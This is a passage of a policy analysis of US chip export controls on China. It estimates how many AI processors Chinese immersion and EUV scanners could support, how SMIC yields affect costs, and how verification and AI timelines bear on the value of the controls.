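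The two bottlenecks overlap, because memory factories use scanners too. Epoch AI relies on a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will expand its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Assuming each wafer needs 20 immersion passes, the extra 70,000 wafers a month would require 16.8 million passes a year. About seven ASML immersion scanners could do this running nonstop, or fourteen at half speed. A ban on immersion scanners would therefore probably slow China's memory expansion more than its production of AI logic, unless CXMT converted existing lines.

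SMIC's yields also raise the cost of each processor. A die works only if no serious defect lands on it, so yield falls quickly as dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area of the die)

For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies and 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, so a wafer would give roughly 49 good dies of the smaller size but only 14 of the larger. This probably explains why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two dies of around 400 square millimetres, whereas the 910C had two of about 665, many of them made by TSMC.

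Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as the best Ascend 950, assuming the Huawei chip costs about $20,000. The gap may be smaller, because the chip may cost less than that. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Spread over 1.5 million processors, that averages $8,000 each, though half are the cheaper version with slower memory.

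### What twenty Chinese scanners could print

Aishengna, the state-owned scanner maker, plans to build about twenty immersion scanners in 2027. The calculation below estimates how many AI processors these scanners could support if they worked.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a year at full speed | 2.4 million per scanner | Ceiling for an ASML NXT:1980Fi, from the American Enterprise Institute |
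| Speed of the Chinese scanner | Half of that | Assumption |
| Immersion passes per 7-nanometre wafer | 60 | Assumption |
| Dies per wafer | 140 | Geometry, for dies of 400 square millimetres |
| Yield | 35% | Assumption, from the phone-chip illustration |
| Dies per processor | 2 | Design of the Ascend 950 |
| Processors that survive final assembly | 80% | Assumption that Epoch AI makes for an earlier Ascend |
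| Computing speed | 0.5 H100-equivalents per processor | Specification of the Ascend 950 |

Twenty scanners would make 24 million passes a year, enough for 400,000 wafers. Each wafer would yield 49 good dies, enough for about 20 finished processors. That would total 8 million processors a year, or 4 million H100-equivalents.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. It would fall to about 1.3 million processors if the scanners ran at a quarter of ASML's ceiling, each wafer took 100 passes and only 20% of the dies worked.

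The same method works for EUV, with different assumptions. Suppose China had five early machines with a 15-watt light source, like the one a Chinese startup demonstrated in October. By the earlier calculation, each would print about 24 wafers an hour. If they ran half the time and each wafer needed EUV for its 12 most critical layers, with immersion scanners printing the rest, the five machines could support about 44,000 wafers a year. A 100-watt source would raise that to 200,000.

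| Machines | Wafers a year | Processors a year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Chinese immersion scanners | 400,000 | 8 million | 4 million |
| The same, with pessimistic assumptions | 120,000 | 1.3 million | 0.7 million |
| Five EUV machines, 15 watts | 44,000 | 0.9 million | 0.4 million |
| Five EUV machines, 100 watts | 200,000 | 4 million | 2 million |
| ASML's 350 immersion scanners in China, at half speed | 7 million | 140 million | 70 million |
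| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | Unknown | 1.5 million | 0.9 million |

The figure for ASML's fleet is a theoretical limit, about three times Nvidia's output. Most of those scanners print memory and ordinary chips, and SMIC has far too few advanced factories to use them all for AI. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Under the assumptions above, that would take 36 ASML scanners running at half speed, about a tenth of the fleet. SemiAnalysis also thinks Huawei could make millions of Ascend dies a month from 20,000 wafers or fewer.

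So denying China more immersion scanners barely limits its output of AI logic today. The ban could limit output if the existing machines stopped working, but twenty Chinese scanners could then replace more than half of SMIC's present advanced capacity. A Chinese toolmaker could supply those while making far fewer scanners than ASML does.

The weak point in this calculation is that the Chinese scanner's overlay is unknown. If it is too poor for multi-patterning, the machine may print only simpler chips. It would still help China indirectly by freeing ASML scanners to make AI processors.

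Early EUV machines would add little to China's chip output. With a 15-watt light source, one machine would make about 105,000 passes a year. Each pass would replace two to four immersion passes, so the machine would do a sixth to a third of the work of one Chinese immersion scanner. China wants EUV mainly because it would let SMIC print finer features.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade, while Nvidia plans to use a 1.6-nanometre-class process in 2028. The EUV ban therefore limits the quality of Chinese chips much more than their number, and the disadvantage grows with each new generation of TSMC's process.

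Huawei hopes to get around this with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks one layer of logic on another, so that two 5-nanometre-class layers take up the space of one. Huawei reports that its first phone chip to use the technique has 54% more transistors in the same area. Epoch AI notes that export controls do not cover most of the machines needed to bond the layers.

But both layers of a LogicFolding chip have to work, so if 70% of phone dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks will. With 800-square-millimetre AI dies at a 12% yield, about 1% of the stacks would work. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend processor until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack much denser logic. If LogicFolding worked at scale, the EUV ban would lose some of its value even if no Chinese firm had built an EUV machine.

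### Three uses of the lever

Governments can use their control over advanced chipmaking to deny computing power to a rival, set conditions on buyers, or count the world's advanced chips under an international agreement. The American debate is mostly about denial, the use that a Chinese-controlled supplier would weaken most.

Denial stops working once Chinese machines can print enough chips of the quality China needs, which will happen at different times for different chips. China may already be close to that point for 7-nanometre logic because it owns so many scanners, but denial still works for chips that need EUV. Even a good Chinese EUV machine would not immediately give China parity, because Huawei would still need HBM. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028.

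Setting conditions on chip sales would probably remain possible for longer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have let close allies buy advanced chips almost freely while capping sales to most other countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that companies in the capped countries could buy more if they cut their supply-chain ties to China and met strict compliance standards. The Trump administration rescinded the policy that May, but a later government could try again.

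Such conditions work as long as the buyer has no better supplier, and Huawei is not yet much of an alternative. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders with it, and Chinese factories can barely keep up. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors and could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. A buyer in the Gulf or South-East Asia would have the same reasons to choose Nvidia and accept American terms. Chips made with a Chinese lithography machine would have to meet demand inside China before Huawei could offer large numbers to buyers elsewhere who disliked the conditions.

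Governments can regulate ASML's own customers even more easily. TSMC and Samsung need ASML's machines, parts and engineers, so governments can require them to check whom they make chips for. These checks can fail, as they did when TSMC sold wafers to Huawei's shell company.

Every chip that needs EUV passes through an ASML machine, and there are few enough of these machines to track individually. In 2026 ASML checked all 314 and found none in mainland China. An inspector who knew where each machine was and how many wafers it had exposed could calculate an upper limit on the number of advanced chips in the world.

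The method is much weaker for immersion scanners, which also print ordinary chips, so inspectors would need to see what the factories make. Outside estimates are too imprecise for an agreement. Cottier and Bye's range for the chips at Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one tool for independent verification. The images are good at showing when a data centre opens, but they show less about what is inside it.

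If a Chinese company also supplied scanners, ASML's records would no longer cover every machine. Counting them would still be possible, but only if China declared the Chinese-made ones and let inspectors check. China could benefit from hiding some, since under the assumptions above, five undeclared immersion scanners could support 2 million processors a year. But those scanners would need a whole chip factory around them, with its own power supply, chemicals and etching machines, which is harder to hide than a laboratory prototype.

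China might also be more willing to let its chips be counted once it had its own supplier. While foreigners can cut off its supply, it has little reason to help them measure how far behind it is. If both sides could make advanced chips, they would have a stronger shared interest in knowing how many the other had. This is a guess about how Beijing would see it, but if it is right, the erosion of ASML's monopoly could make an agreement easier to negotiate, though harder to verify.

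### Models, machines and the arrival of advanced AI

China trails the United States by less in its best AI models than in chips. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead and that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the models' lead at up to nine months.

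A rough calculation shows why this is surprising. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about two years of growth. If models improved only with computing power, Chinese models would be about two years behind.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese labs did not have to rely on Chinese chips. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres just outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and the American AI companies moved to close off all three. If they succeed, the gap in chipmaking will matter more. Huawei makes about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, a gap equal to three and a half years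 of growth at the same rate.

AI labs also need computing power to serve their models, not only to train them. Fedasiuk and Torres say that China makes far less of it than its labs need to serve users around the world. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices may explain some of the gap.

The dates for Chinese machines are uncertain. Forecasts of when China will produce immersion scanners at scale range from about 2028 to the mid-2030s. People close to the Shenzhen EUV project expect its first working chips around 2030, and Epoch AI does not expect China's advanced lithography machines until after that. Assuming volume production takes at least three years after the first working chips, Chinese EUV could not matter much before about 2033.

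Forecasts for AI that can match the best human researchers are spread even more widely, from the next few years to 2040 and later. The controls' effect on Chinese toolmakers matters only for some of these dates. Suppose that China would have EUV machines in volume in 2034 with the controls and in 2038 without them. (Both years are invented.)

| Advanced AI arrives | Chinese EUV in volume by then | What the acceleration costs |
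|---|---|---|
| 2030 | No, in either case | Nothing |
| 2036 | Only because of the controls | The lever, when it is most needed |
| 2045 | Yes, in either case | Little |

The real boundaries would be less sharp, because a country needs time to turn machines into large numbers of chips, and a four-year head start would still leave China with more chips in 2045 than it would otherwise have. Still, the critics' premise is strongest if advanced AI arrives in the middle or late 2030s and weak if it arrives by about 2030, because the erosion would then come too late to undo what denial had gained. To accept their argument, a government that expected AI in the 2030s would also have to believe that it could have saved the lever for later without China preparing in the meantime.

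With a short timeline, it matters how much a lead of months is worth. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) as central to the debate over controls. If each generation speeds up the next, a nine-month lead could grow into a much larger one, and even a few years of denial would be very valuable. If Chinese labs can keep catching up by copying, the same lead would be worth much less. Anthropic, an American AI company with a commercial interest in the outcome, argues that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 if they tighten controls now, and that China could otherwise be competitive near the frontier.

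People who expect advanced AI that soon have more reason to worry about chip sales than about Chinese scanners. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips, made without any Chinese lithography machines, would provide more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year.
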